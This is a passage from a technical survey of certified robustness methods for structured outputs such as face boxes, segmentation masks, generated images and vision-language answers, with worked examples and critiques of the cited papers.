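3. The ball around f̄(x) already contains more than half of the outputs for x′ with radius R, so the smallest ball that contains half of them can't have a larger radius. Both radii are therefore at most R.

We can find R without trying every x′ by applying the smoothing bound in reverse. If a ball around f̄(x) holds more than Φ(ε1/σ) of the outputs at x, it also holds more than half of the outputs at every x′ within ε1 of x. For ε1 = σ, the ball must hold more than about 84.1% of the outputs at x.

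### The two algorithms

The exact smoothed output depends on infinitely many noisy copies, so Kumar and Goldstein approximate it. Their first algorithm computes the output:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x and run f on each.
2. For every output, compute the median distance to all the outputs, and choose the one with the smallest median. The ball around it with that median as its radius contains half of the sample.
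3. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count the share ρ of their outputs that fall inside this ball.
4. Return the chosen output if the sampling error is small enough, and abstain otherwise.

In some spaces, finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. The second step avoids this search by considering only outputs of f as centres, which at most doubles the radius. If the best possible ball has radius r, any two outputs in it are at most 2r apart, since each is within r of the centre. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore covers all the others. For example, with outputs of −100, −1, 1 and 100, the best ball that holds half of them has its centre at 0 and a radius of 1, while the best ball centred on an output has a radius of 2. Using only these centres also ensures that the smoothed output is always something the model returned,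 such as a proper box, rather than a blend of several outputs.

The fourth step compares two quantities with a margin Δ that the user sets in advance. The first is Δ1 = √(ln(2/α1)/(2n)), where α1 is the accepted probability of error. The second is Δ2 = ½ − (ρ − Δ1), which measures how far below one half the ball's true share of outputs could be. With n = 5,000 and α1 = 0.005, Δ1 is 0.024. If Δ = 0.05, the algorithm abstains when fewer than about 47.4% of the fresh outputs fall inside the ball. The guarantee covers only outputs that the algorithm returns, so a deployed system needs a fallback for abstentions.

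The second algorithm computes the certificate:

1. Draw m new noisy copies of x and measure the distance from each output to the smoothed output.
2. Compute p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε1/σ), the share of outputs that the ball must hold at x.
3. Add an allowance for sampling error to get q = p + √(ln(1/α2)/(2m)), where α2 is again an accepted probability of error.
4. Let R̂ be the distance that a share q of the sampled distances does not exceed, and set ε2 = 3R̂.

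The margin Δ appears in p because the sampled ball at x′ may hold as little as ½ − Δ of the outputs. The ball around the smoothed output at x must then hold more than ½ + Δ for the two to overlap. The factor is 3 instead of 2 because the shortcut can double the radius of the ball at x′, so the two radii add up to 2R̂ + R̂. Kumar and Goldstein set α1 and α2 to 0.005 each, so the certificate holds with probability at least 99%.

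### A worked certificate

This example uses ε1 = σ, Δ = 0.05, m = 10,000 and α2 = 0.005. Since Φ⁻¹(0.55) ≈ 0.126, p = Φ(1.126) ≈ 0.870. Adding the sampling allowance of √(5.30/20,000) ≈ 0.016 gives q ≈ 0.886. The certified output radius ε2 is three times the 88.6th percentile of the sampled distances.

If that percentile is a Jaccard distance of 0.06, ε2 is 0.18 and the IoU between the clean and perturbed outputs is at least 0.82. If it is 1/3 or more, ε2 is at least 1, and the certificate is empty because no Jaccard distance exceeds 1. A box that shifts sideways by a fifth of its width has an IoU of 2/3 with the original. So if 12% of the noisy copies move the box that far, center smoothing guarantees nothing, even though those boxes are all still close to the original.

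The required percentile rises quickly with the ratio of ε1 to σ:

| ε1/σ | p | q with m = 10,000 | q with m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| 1.5 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.9995 | 0.985 |
| 2.5 | 0.996 | above 1, no certificate | 0.997 |

A higher ratio can nevertheless give a better certificate. For a fixed ε1, it means less noise, so the outputs lie closer together. Kumar and Goldstein found that ε2 fell as they raised the ratio, until q exceeded 1 and the procedure failed.

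The bound can be loose, for example when a model returns its input unchanged. If the input is a single number and moves by σ, the exact smoothed output also moves by σ. The 88.6th percentile of the distance from the centre is about 1.58σ, so the certificate is about 4.7σ. The gap grows with the number of values. If the model copies 128 numbers and d is the ℓ2 distance, two noisy copies are typically 16σ apart, because the noise in all 128 numbers adds up. The certificate then exceeds 40σ, although the exact centre still moves by σ. Center smoothing works best for models that remove most of the noise before it reaches the output.

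### How the distance sets the strength of the bound

The proof needs d to be symmetric and to obey the triangle inequality, but not to separate all different outputs, so a pseudometric is enough. Under a relaxed triangle inequality with constant γ, the factor grows in two places. Two outputs in the best ball of radius r can now be 2γr apart, and combining the two balls multiplies the sum of their radii by γ:

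ε2 = γ(1 + 2γ)R̂.

The factor is 3 for γ = 1, 6 for γ = 3/2 and 10 for γ = 2. LPIPS and cosine distance have γ = 2, so if the 88.6th percentile of LPIPS is 0.01, the certificate is 0.10.

One can also certify the square root of LPIPS, which obeys the ordinary triangle inequality. The percentile becomes √0.01 = 0.1, the certificate on the root scale is 0.3, and squaring it gives an LPIPS bound of 0.09. In general, the factor on the original scale is 9 instead of 10. This takes no extra computation, because taking roots keeps the distances in the same order, so the algorithm chooses the same centre and the percentile falls on the same sample.

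For LPIPS and cosine distance, the approximate triangle inequality explains very little of the looseness in the center smoothing bound, although *LipSim* blames it for making the bound "excessively loose". It makes the bound 10/9 as large as it needs to be. With an exact centre instead of an approximate one, it would add nothing, because applying the relaxed inequality and squaring the ordinary bound would both give a factor of 4. Most of the apparent growth from 3 to 10 comes from squaring, since a factor of 3 in the distance between feature vectors is a factor of 9 in the squared distance, and the same images satisfy both limits. The bound may well be loose, but the main causes are the factor of 3 itself, the high percentile and the noise that reaches the output. *LipSim* also makes a valid objection to the computation needed to sample for every input.

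Changing the scale helps more for Dice distance. If the percentile is 0.05, applying the factor of 6 directly gives a certificate of 0.30. Converting the percentile to Jaccard distance gives 0.095, multiplying by 3 gives 0.286, and converting back gives a Dice certificate of 0.167.

The largest possible value of a distance also matters, because a certificate above it is empty:

| Distance | Factor on R̂ | Largest value | R̂ at which the certificate becomes empty |
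|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Dice, directly | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Dice, through Jaccard | varies | 1 | 1/5 |
| One minus generalized IoU | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Cosine, directly | 10 | 2 | 1/5 |
| Cosine, through its square root | 9 | 2 | 2/9 |
| Angular | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| W1 with diameter D | 3 | D | D/3 |

Suppose the percentile corresponds to a sideways shift by 30% of the box's width. The Jaccard distance is then 0.46, and three times that exceeds 1, the maximum Jaccard distance, so the Jaccard certificate rules nothing out. One minus generalized IoU is also 0.46, but its certificate of 1.38 still limits how far the box can move. If the perturbed box has the same size and stays in the same rows, the gap between the two boxes can be at most 1.25 times their width. This bound doesn't guarantee that the boxes overlap, but it might help a tracker that searches for a face near its last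 position.

For some outputs, the maximum distance is lower than the table's value. If pixel values are never negative, the angle between two images can't exceed 90 degrees, so their angular distance is at most 0.5. The certificate is then vacuous once R̂ reaches 1/6.

### Experiments

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on three kinds of output. For each setting, they certified fifty random test examples and reported the median ε2 and the median smoothing error, which is the distance between the base and smoothed models' outputs on the clean input. Each example took one to three minutes on a single graphics card.

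#### Face boxes

The first experiment used MTCNN, a pre-trained face detector, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The output distance was Jaccard distance, with n = 5,000, m = 10,000 and input radii from 0.1 to 0.5. With ε1 = 2σ, the median ε2 stayed below 0.2 at every radius, which guarantees an IoU of at least 0.8 between the smoothed detector's clean and perturbed boxes for at least half the images. The smoothed detector's boxes also overlapped closely with the original detector's.

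At this ratio q is 0.9995, so R̂ is about the fifth-largest of the 10,000 distances. An ε2 below 0.2 means R̂ was below 0.067, so for the median photograph, nearly all of the noisy copies gave a box whose IoU with the smoothed box was above 0.93. The detector was very stable under random noise, and the certificate extends this stability to attacks on the smoothed version. Since a missing box counts as an overlap of zero, the certificate also rules out an attack that makes the face disappear.

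#### Generated images

The second experiment used BigGAN, which generates 128 by 128 images from a list of 128 numbers called a latent vector. Kumar and Goldstein perturbed the latent vector and used LPIPS to measure the change in the image. To save memory, they compared only about 30 candidate centres with the n = 2,000 sampled outputs, which takes about 60,000 distances instead of 4 million. The chance that none of the 30 candidates falls inside a ball that holds half of the outputs is about one in a billion.

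The smoothing error remained low, but the certified radius grew faster with ε1 than in the other experiments. They attributed the faster growth to the factor of 10. They could also certify only small input radii, from 0.01 to 0.05. A vector of 128 standard normal numbers has a length of about 11, so 0.05 is less than 0.5% of that length.

They report using Δ = 0.8 here. That can't be right, because ½ + Δ is a probability, so Δ must lie between 0 and ½. They probably meant 0.08. With m = 10,000, that value would give a valid q at the ratios used in this experiment, 1 and 1.5, but q would exceed 1 at a ratio of 2.

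#### Reconstructed images

The third experiment used image total variation distance on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. One model compressed each image to 256 numbers and rebuilt it. Another reconstructed each image from 256 random measurements, with the perturbation applied to the measurements. The input radius ε1 ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, and each certificate used a million samples. The certified output radius grew with ε1, and the smoothing error stayed well below the certified radius.

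Kumar and Goldstein compare these results with the largest possible distances, which they give as 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10. Both figures are half the true maxima, which are 2,916 and 11,532. The error makes their results look worse than they are, because it doubles the size of each certificate relative to the maximum.

The maximum is a poor reference point in any case, because only extreme pairs of images come near it. A handwritten "1" that is 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall has an outline of 44. Erasing it produces a distance of 44, which is 1.5% of the maximum of 2,916. A certificate of 2% of the maximum would therefore sound strong but allow the whole digit to vanish. On CIFAR-10, erasing a white 10 by 10 square from a black background produces a distance of 120, about 1% of the maximum for that dataset.

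#### Comparisons and training

Kumar and Goldstein also compared center smoothing with an earlier bound for models that average their noisy outputs, using ℓ2 as the output distance. At ε1 = 2σ, the earlier bound is 19.04 for MNIST and 37.69 for CIFAR-10, and the center smoothing certificates were lower at every radius. The earlier bound is a weak baseline because it multiplies the total variation bound for the noise, 0.68, by the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two images, regardless of the input image.

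The base models for reconstruction were trained on images with the same amount of noise as in the smoothing step. Without this noise in training, both the smoothing error and the certified radius got worse, although the certificates did not become empty.

### What the certificates cover

A median below 0.2 shows that at least half of the fifty photographs had certificates below 0.2. The other half could have had much weaker or even empty ones. The median is also uncertain because the sample has only fifty photographs. With about 97% confidence, the median over all possible test photographs lies between the 18th and 33rd smallest values in the sample. A safety case would need the share of inputs with ε2 below the required limit, which a median doesn't provide.

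The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. The base model's output can still change sharply at some x′ within ε1 of x. To benefit from the certificate, a system has to run the base model thousands of times for every input, during use as well as testing. The smoothed output is also random, so two runs on the same input can give different outputs. Because x′ = x is allowed, ε2 also limits how far apart those outputs can be.

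A certificate doesn't establish that an output is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that attacked inputs can receive certificates too. They add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where successful perturbations can't be. For structured outputs, a user can't tell from a certificate whether somebody has tampered with the received input, but the certificate does limit any damage. If the clean input lies within ε1 of the received one, its smoothed output lies within ε2 of the smoothed output the user sees.

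The input norm also matters, because Kumar and Goldstein certify ℓ2 perturbations while many attack experiments use ℓ∞ limits. *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the same line of work, shows that smoothing with independent noise gives weaker ℓ∞ certificates as the number of input values grows, and no meaningful ones for images. Even with ε1 = 2σ, covering an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on a 512 by 512 colour image would take noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

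### Later extensions

The overlap argument works for any kind of noise, as long as there is a bound on how much an event's probability can change. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) points out that the same certification procedure can use the bounds for a different smoothing scheme. For instance, a scheme designed for attacks that replace a patch of the image would yield certificates for image reconstruction under those attacks.

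*Robustness Certification for Structured Prediction with General Inputs via Safe Region Modeling* (Shao, Wang and Yan, 2023) covers distances that may not satisfy the triangle inequality. As Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the method, it keeps the enclosing ball but treats "inside" and "outside" as two classes, then applies the classifier certificate. If 97.7% of the noisy outputs at x lie inside, a majority stays inside for perturbations up to about 2σ. The method compares the new outputs directly with the old centre, so it doesn't need the triangle inequality to relate them through a shared output. However, it only guarantees where most noisy outputs fall, and using that to bound the distance between two smoothed outputs would require the triangle inequality.

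A model can legitimately have more than one answer for the same input. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to an oncoming car turning and 0.4 to it waiting, and the two paths end 10 metres apart. A mean would put the car between them, where it is unlikely to go. Center smoothing picks one of the two paths, but a ball that holds 88.6% of the outputs must also include the other, so the certificate is about 30 metres.

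*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) keeps such alternatives apart. The method sorts the noisy outputs into clusters, discards outliers and averages within each cluster, then returns one of the averages at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. Its certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the result falls within a set of boxes, one around each cluster. The certificate uses the smoothing bound in both directions, because a perturbation can make an alternative more or less likely. For example, a perturbation of size 0.5σ can lower a cluster's probability from 0.6 to 0.40 or raise it to 0.77.

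They tested the method on 200 inputs from a driving simulator. Its predictions had a W2 distance of 3.80 from those of the noisy base model, 27% less than the 5.18 for a trimmed average. The experiment measured distance to the model's own noisy outputs, not to the true distribution as the abstract says, so the result shows how much of the model's uncertainty smoothing preserves rather than how accurate the predictions are. A second test used the predictions to decide when a car should go. Both vehicles went in 2.5% of cases under clustered smoothing, 7.5% under the plain average and 16.5% under the trimmed one.

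In a drone simulation with two gaps between obstacles, the controller that used the trimmed average steered towards the obstacle in the middle. It crashed on 41 of 100 flights, compared with 36 for the original controller and 10 for the clustered version. Figueiredo and colleagues concede that the bounds can weaken as the number of clusters grows and that, as with center smoothing, they cover only the smoothed model.

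### Certifying a class of answers

It is hard to find a distance between texts that reflects meaning. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid output distances by working with classes. They study models that take an image and a text prompt and return text. A second language model, which they call an oracle, sorts the answers into a few classes, and they certify the majority class. Treating each distinct text as its own class would be useless, because noisy copies of the image rarely produce exactly the same wording.

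The oracle can sort answers by labeling them as harmful or harmless, mapping them to a robot's fixed list of commands, or grouping those that mean the same. In all three cases, the noise and the attack affect only the image, and the prompt stays fixed.

This is center smoothing with a very coarse distance, which is 0 within a class and 1 between classes. With the settings of the worked certificate, ε2 is 0 if at least 88.6% of the outputs share a class. A direct vote needs only about 84.1%, plus an allowance for sampling error, because it avoids the margin Δ. The drawback is that any change within a class has distance 0, so the certificate still holds if a refusal turns into a harmless but false answer.

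The oracle can make mistakes. Suppose it mislabels answers of either class at the same rate e, below one half. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the oracle reports a share of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Solving for p gives (reported share − e)/(1 − 2e). If the reported share is 0.90 and e is 0.05, the true share is 0.944, and the certified radius grows from 1.28σ to 1.59σ. Whenever the reported share is above one half, the true share is at least as high, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that the reported share is safe to use even when e is unknown.

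That conclusion depends on errors being equally common in both directions. If an oracle never mislabels a harmless answer but passes 20% of harmful ones, and only 45% of the answers are harmless, it labels 45% + 11% = 56% as harmless. The procedure then certifies "harmless" although most answers are harmful. The correction also needs the exact error rate. If someone assumes e = 0.05 but the oracle makes no mistakes, the correction raises a true share of 0.90 to 0.944, and the radius is too large.

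Grouping answers by meaning has a further difficulty: equivalence may not be transitive, much as a distance may violate the triangle inequality. An oracle might judge "about 10" equivalent to "about 11", and "about 11" equivalent to "about 12", but not "about 10" equivalent to "about 12". The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of each group, so the groups, and possibly the winner, would depend on the order of the answers.

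They ran LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on harmful requests paired with images, with σ = 0.5 and Gemma 2 as the oracle. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of that with 1,000 samples and about half of that with 10,000. They had derived a formula for this loss, in which the radius with n samples is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of its ideal value, with z = 3.29 at their confidence level. The formula predicts ratios of 56% and 49%. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38.

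For at least one request, no certificate was possible because most of the answers were harmful. Even where the certificate holds, it covers only the majority label, not each answer. If 90% of the answers are harmless, one noisy image in ten still produces a harmful answer, so a system that relies on the certificate must show the user an answer from the majority class.

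## Certified bounds for segmentation and object detection

Center smoothing works with almost any output distance, but it multiplies the bound by 3 or more. Methods built only for masks or only for boxes can avoid that factor. They bound the label of each pixel, the number of pixels that change, or the position of each side of a box. A user can then convert these bounds into a bound on overlap.

### Certifying pixels one by one

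A mask is a grid of labels, so the classifier certificate from randomized smoothing applies to each pixel. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain why the two obvious ways of using it fail. A vote on whole masks rarely produces a majority, which is why center smoothing uses a ball instead. Certifying every pixel and keeping the smallest radius fails because one unstable pixel, such as one on the border between two objects, makes the radius for the whole image too small to be useful.

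Their method, SegCertify, abstains on unstable pixels instead. The user chooses a threshold τ between ½ and 1, and the method then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a few noisy copies of the image and note the most common class at each pixel.
2. Run it on n fresh copies and count how often each pixel gets that class.
3. Test for each pixel whether the true probability of the class exceeds τ. Return the class if the test succeeds, and abstain if it doesn't.

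All certified pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.41 for τ = 0.95.

Photographs in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so testing each pixel takes about 2.1 million tests per image. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a pixel, one image could contain about 2,100 wrong certificates. SegCertify limits the chance of even one wrong certificate in the image to α = 0.1%. It uses the Holm correction, which sorts the N pixels from strongest to weakest evidence, then tests the first at error level α/N, the second at α/(N − 1), and so on until a pixel fails.

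The first level is about 5 in 10 billion. With τ = 0.75 and n = 100, a pixel meets it if at least 98 copies agree. With τ = 0.95, 100 copies are too few even if they all agree, because a class with a probability of exactly 0.95 would win all 100 in 0.6% of cases. The smallest number that can meet the level is 419, if all agree, and Fischer and colleagues used 500 for this threshold.

An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change a certified pixel to another class but may be able to make SegCertify abstain on it. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one in the theorem, under which a certified pixel keeps its output for every perturbation within the radius. For example, if a class has a probability of 0.76 at x, a perturbation as large as the radius can lower it to 0.51. The class is still the most common, but its probability is now below τ = 0.75, so SegCertify would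 abstain on the perturbed image. Ruling out abstention as well would require a probability above 0.91 at x.

On 100 Cityscapes images, SegCertify certified the correct class for 88% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. The same network without smoothing classified 91% of pixels correctly, and a network trained without noise classified 97% correctly. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 cut certified accuracy to 34%, but shrinking the images to a quarter of their width and height before running the network kept it at 82%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that resizing removes some of the noise.

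### Scoring abstentions

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) apply SegCertify to attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a classifier. They report the share of pixels on which the method does not abstain. This metric suits attribution maps, which have no ground truth, but for segmentation it measures only stability.

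Massena and colleagues count every abstained pixel as an error, because the system that uses the mask still has to handle that pixel. This seems right for pixel accuracy, since accuracy cannot fall if a fallback rule later picks a class for the abstained pixels, and the score remains a valid lower bound.

Abstaining can raise IoU, because Fischer and colleagues compute it from the pixels that SegCertify assigns to a class. An abstention can therefore count as a miss but never as a false alarm. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and a model finds 90 of them but also labels 40 background pixels "pedestrian". Its IoU is 90/140 = 0.64. If SegCertify abstains on the 40 false pixels and on 20 of the correct ones, IoU rises to 70/100 = 0.70, even though fewer pedestrian pixels are labelled correctly. This may partly explain why the certified mIoU on Cityscapes, 0.59, was higher than the 0.57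 of the network without smoothing.

Computing a lower bound on IoU requires counting each abstention as an error, either a miss inside the pedestrian or a false alarm outside it. In the example, the bound is 70/(100 + 40) = 0.50.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstention by giving unstable pixels a coarser label where possible, such as "vehicle" when predictions on the noisy copies are split between "car" and "truck". On 200 images from PASCAL-Context, with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this lowered the abstention rate from 20% to 16%.

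### Collective certificates

Adding up per-pixel certificates doesn't account for the attacker having to fool all the pixels with the same image. Suppose two pixels in opposite corners each depend only on their own corner, and changing either pixel's label takes an ℓ2 change of 0.3 in its corner. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can change either label, so the separate certificates guarantee neither. But changing both takes √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, which exceeds the budget, so at least one pixel keeps its label. A collective certificate gives the number of pixels guaranteed to keep their labels in any single perturbed image within the budget.

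Such a certificate requires information about how sensitive each pixel's prediction is to perturbations in different parts of the image. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, show that certified radii alone give no improvement over certifying each pixel separately, because one perturbation might change the prediction at every pixel whose radius is below the budget. Their earlier certificate, from 2021, helps only if each output depends on a small, known part of the input, but most modern segmentation networks use the whole image to predict each pixel, even if nearby pixels matter most.

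Their newer method, localized smoothing, divides the image into a grid. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds little noise in and near that cell and more noise far away. The certificate for each pixel then has the form

Σ w_i (x′_i − x_i)² < η,

where the weight w_i is small wherever the noise was strong. An optimisation program looks for the division of the attacker's budget among the cells that breaks the most pixels. Solving it exactly can be slow, but a simplified linear version still gives a valid bound.

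Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on photographs from PASCAL VOC with a common segmentation network, U-Net. In one setting, the collective certificate gave guarantees up to a budget of 1.15, compared with 0.45 from adding up the separate certificates. However, the 15 cells needed 15 times as many noisy images, and SegCertify did better at most noise levels when it was allowed the same total. They also tried center smoothing, which can use the number of changed pixels as its distance. On a version of the network that processed each quarter of the image separately, both SegCertify and localized smoothing had better trade-offs between accuracy and certified radius than center smoothing did.

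### Sorting pixels by their margins

Massena and colleagues obtain a collective certificate without noise. They build a segmentation network from layers with a limited Lipschitz constant, so that they know a constant L for the scores of all pixels taken together. The certificate then takes four steps:

1. Run the network once. For each correctly labelled pixel, compute the margin M between its two highest scores.
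2. Convert each margin to a cost, r = M/(√2 · L), which is the smallest input change that could flip this pixel. Pixels that are already wrong cost nothing.
3. An input change of ε1 moves the full list of scores by at most L · ε1 in the ℓ2 norm. Each pixel has its own entries in that list, so a group of pixels can flip together only if the squares of their costs add up to at most ε1².
4. Sort the costs from lowest to highest and add up the squares until the next one would exceed ε1². The number of pixels added is the largest number that can be wrong.

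The last step solves a knapsack problem, which means choosing items to maximize total value within a limited capacity. Knapsack problems are often hard, but here every pixel has the same value, so it is optimal to take the pixels that use the least capacity first.

Suppose flipping each of six pixels requires a perturbation of at least 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20, respectively, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. The squares of the first four add up to 0.0086, and the fifth brings the total to 0.0150, which exceeds the squared budget of 0.0100. At most four pixels can therefore flip, whereas separate certificates would allow five flips. Flipping five pixels would take a budget of at least √0.0150 ≈ 0.122.

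Replacing the true labels with the labels the network predicts on the clean input turns the result into a certificate of stability. Counting only one object's pixels bounds the share of that object that the network can miss. Every version of the bound assumes that an attacker can distribute the change in scores among the pixels at will. Often no real input would produce the worst-case distribution, so the bound is pessimistic.

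#### Results on street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared certified pixel accuracy on 1,024 × 1,024-pixel Cityscapes images. They ran SegCertify on an ordinary network of the same design, trained with noise.

| Input radius | Method | Network runs | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
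| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz network comes within 1.3 percentage points of SegCertify at a radius of 0.1 and is about 600 times faster, but much of the speed difference may come from how SegCertify is implemented. Going from 60 to 120 runs adds only three seconds, so most of the minute SegCertify takes must be spent outside the network, presumably on the statistical test for each pixel. After 80 runs, a pixel's count can take only 81 values, so a small lookup table could replace a million tests. The Lipschitz network would probably still be faster, but by a factor of less than 100.

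Another experiment applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network, using small photographs of pets. SegCertify's certificate was the stronger one only when it used more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The Lipschitz bound is therefore fairly good for the network it comes from, and the main drawback is that Lipschitz networks are less accurate. When trained for accuracy alone, a Lipschitz network labelled 92.07% of Cityscapes pixels correctly and had an mIoU of 51.80, compared with 94.41% and 64.55 for its ordinary counterpart. Its margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the certified networks are even less accurate.

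The radii are also very small. An ℓ2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of this size, shifts each value by about 1/70 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

#### Results on polyps

The second application was finding polyps, growths on the bowel wall, in endoscope images. The measure was the false negative rate, the share of polyp pixels that the network misses. The average certified worst case was 0.612 at a radius of 0.1, 0.768 at 0.2 and 0.871 at 0.3.

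On average, then, at least 39% of the polyp's pixels stay marked under any perturbation of size 0.1. That could be enough to draw a surgeon's attention if it held for every image, but an average doesn't guarantee that. An average of 0.612 could also mean that 61% of the polyps disappear completely while the network finds the rest in full. In one sample image from Massena and colleagues, the certified rate is only 0.14 at a radius of 0.25, so the certificates vary a lot between images.

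The true worst case may be much better, but the proof doesn't rule out losing most polyp pixels, even for a change that averages about a seventeenth of a grey level per value. The proof would be far too weak as the main argument for using such a system.

They also calculated the budget an attacker needs to push the false negative rate to 0.7, which averaged at least 0.423. This is compatible with the certified rate of 0.768 at a budget of 0.2, even though 0.768 is already above 0.7, because one figure averages budgets across images and the other averages rates. A few images that need a very large budget can raise the mean budget a lot, but no image can lower the mean rate by more than its own share of the average.

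#### Worst-case IoU for a class

An attacker can lower the IoU of a class in two ways. Flipping pixels inside the object shrinks the intersection, and turning outside pixels into the class enlarges the union. If the true object has n pixels, of which the network misses a, and b outside pixels wrongly receive the class, then

IoU = (n − a) / (n + b).

In their appendix, Massena and colleagues try every split of the budget between the two kinds of damage. Within each split, they first take the pixels that require the least budget, and they keep the split with the lowest IoU. The budget needed to change an outside pixel depends on the gap between its top score and its score for the class under attack.

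| Input radius | Certified worst-case IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.075 | 6.49% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

At the radius where certified pixel accuracy is still 81.80%, the guarantee for people is close to zero. The paper attributes this difficulty to the small share of pixels that people occupy. The true bounds may be even lower, because the appendix's formula for the costs omits the division by √2. If the code also omits it, the reported values hold only for radii about 0.71 times as large.

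### From flipped pixels to overlap

Many certificates give only a limit k on the number of pixels that change anywhere in the image. A short derivation turns this into a limit on the Jaccard distance. Let the object have n pixels in the clean mask, and suppose the perturbation removes a of them and adds b others. Then a + b is at most k, and the clean and perturbed masks together cover n + b pixels, so

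Jaccard distance = (a + b) / (n + b) ≤ (a + b) / n ≤ k/n.

If k is at most n, an attacker who removes k pixels and adds none attains this limit. If k is larger than n, the object may disappear and the bound is empty. With k = 400, the guarantee depends entirely on the size of the object:

| Object size n | Largest Jaccard distance | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
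| 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The same certificate nearly fixes the outline of a 40,000-pixel bus and allows a 400-pixel pedestrian to vanish.

The derivation also works with the true mask in place of the clean one, if k is the largest possible number of wrong pixels. With a certified accuracy of 81.80% on a 1,024 by 1,024 image, up to about 191,000 pixels may be wrong. An IoU of at least 0.5 is then guaranteed only for objects that cover more than 36% of the image. A road might cover that much, but a pedestrian almost never would.

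For an object of n pixels, separate limits on the number of pixels it can lose (a) and gain (b) give a better bound on IoU, (n − a)/(n + b). If at most 40 of a pedestrian's 400 pixels can flip and at most 100 outside pixels can turn into "pedestrian", the pedestrian's IoU is at least 360/500 = 0.72, however many pixels change between "road" and "pavement". A certificate for small objects should therefore count flips per class or per object.

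### Median smoothing for boxes

A box consists of four numbers, so bounding each number bounds the box. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, run a detector on many noisy copies of an image and take the median of each coordinate. For any perturbation up to ε1, the new median lies between two percentiles of the same coordinate at x:

Φ(−ε1/σ) and Φ(ε1/σ).

With ε1 = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If 68% of the noisy copies put the left side of a box between columns 38 and 43, and the rest are split equally on either side, no perturbation of size at most ε1 can move the median out of that range. The proof applies the smoothing bound for yes-or-no questions to whether the left side is at or before column 43. The answer is yes for 84.1% of the noisy copies of x, so it is still yes for at least half of the noisy copies of x′.

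This bound can be much tighter than the one from center smoothing. For a model that returns a single input number x unchanged, the two percentiles lie σ below and σ above x, which is exactly how far the median can move. Center smoothing gives a bound of about 4.7σ for the same model. Averaging the coordinates would give a looser bound that depends on the full range of possible values, such as the width of the image.

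One drawback is that the four medians may come from different boxes, so they can form a box that the detector never returned. For example, if three copies give boxes that span columns 0 to 10, 2 to 20 and 5 to 12, the median left side is 2 and the median right side is 12, which matches none of the three. Center smoothing avoids this because it always returns one of the actual outputs.

Taking a median also requires comparing the same box across all copies, so Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or by the detector's confidence. But if noise adds a false box at the start of the list, every later box moves down one place. To limit this shift, they keep separate lists for each label or for each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. With lists for each label, an extra dog box doesn't change the positions of the car boxes. They treat the label as a fifth number, which is certain only if its lower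 and upper bounds are equal. They give missing boxes infinite coordinates, so an infinite bound means the box may disappear.

The method treats the detector as a black box, so Chiang and colleagues could apply it to YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN without retraining them. A separate network first removes most of the added noise, which keeps the coordinates closer together and strengthens the certificate.

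### Interval bounds on IoU

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, derive intervals for the box coordinates without random sampling, using a verifier that follows a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. The intervals are certain to hold for every input in the set, though they may be wider than necessary. The four intervals must still be converted into one interval for IoU.

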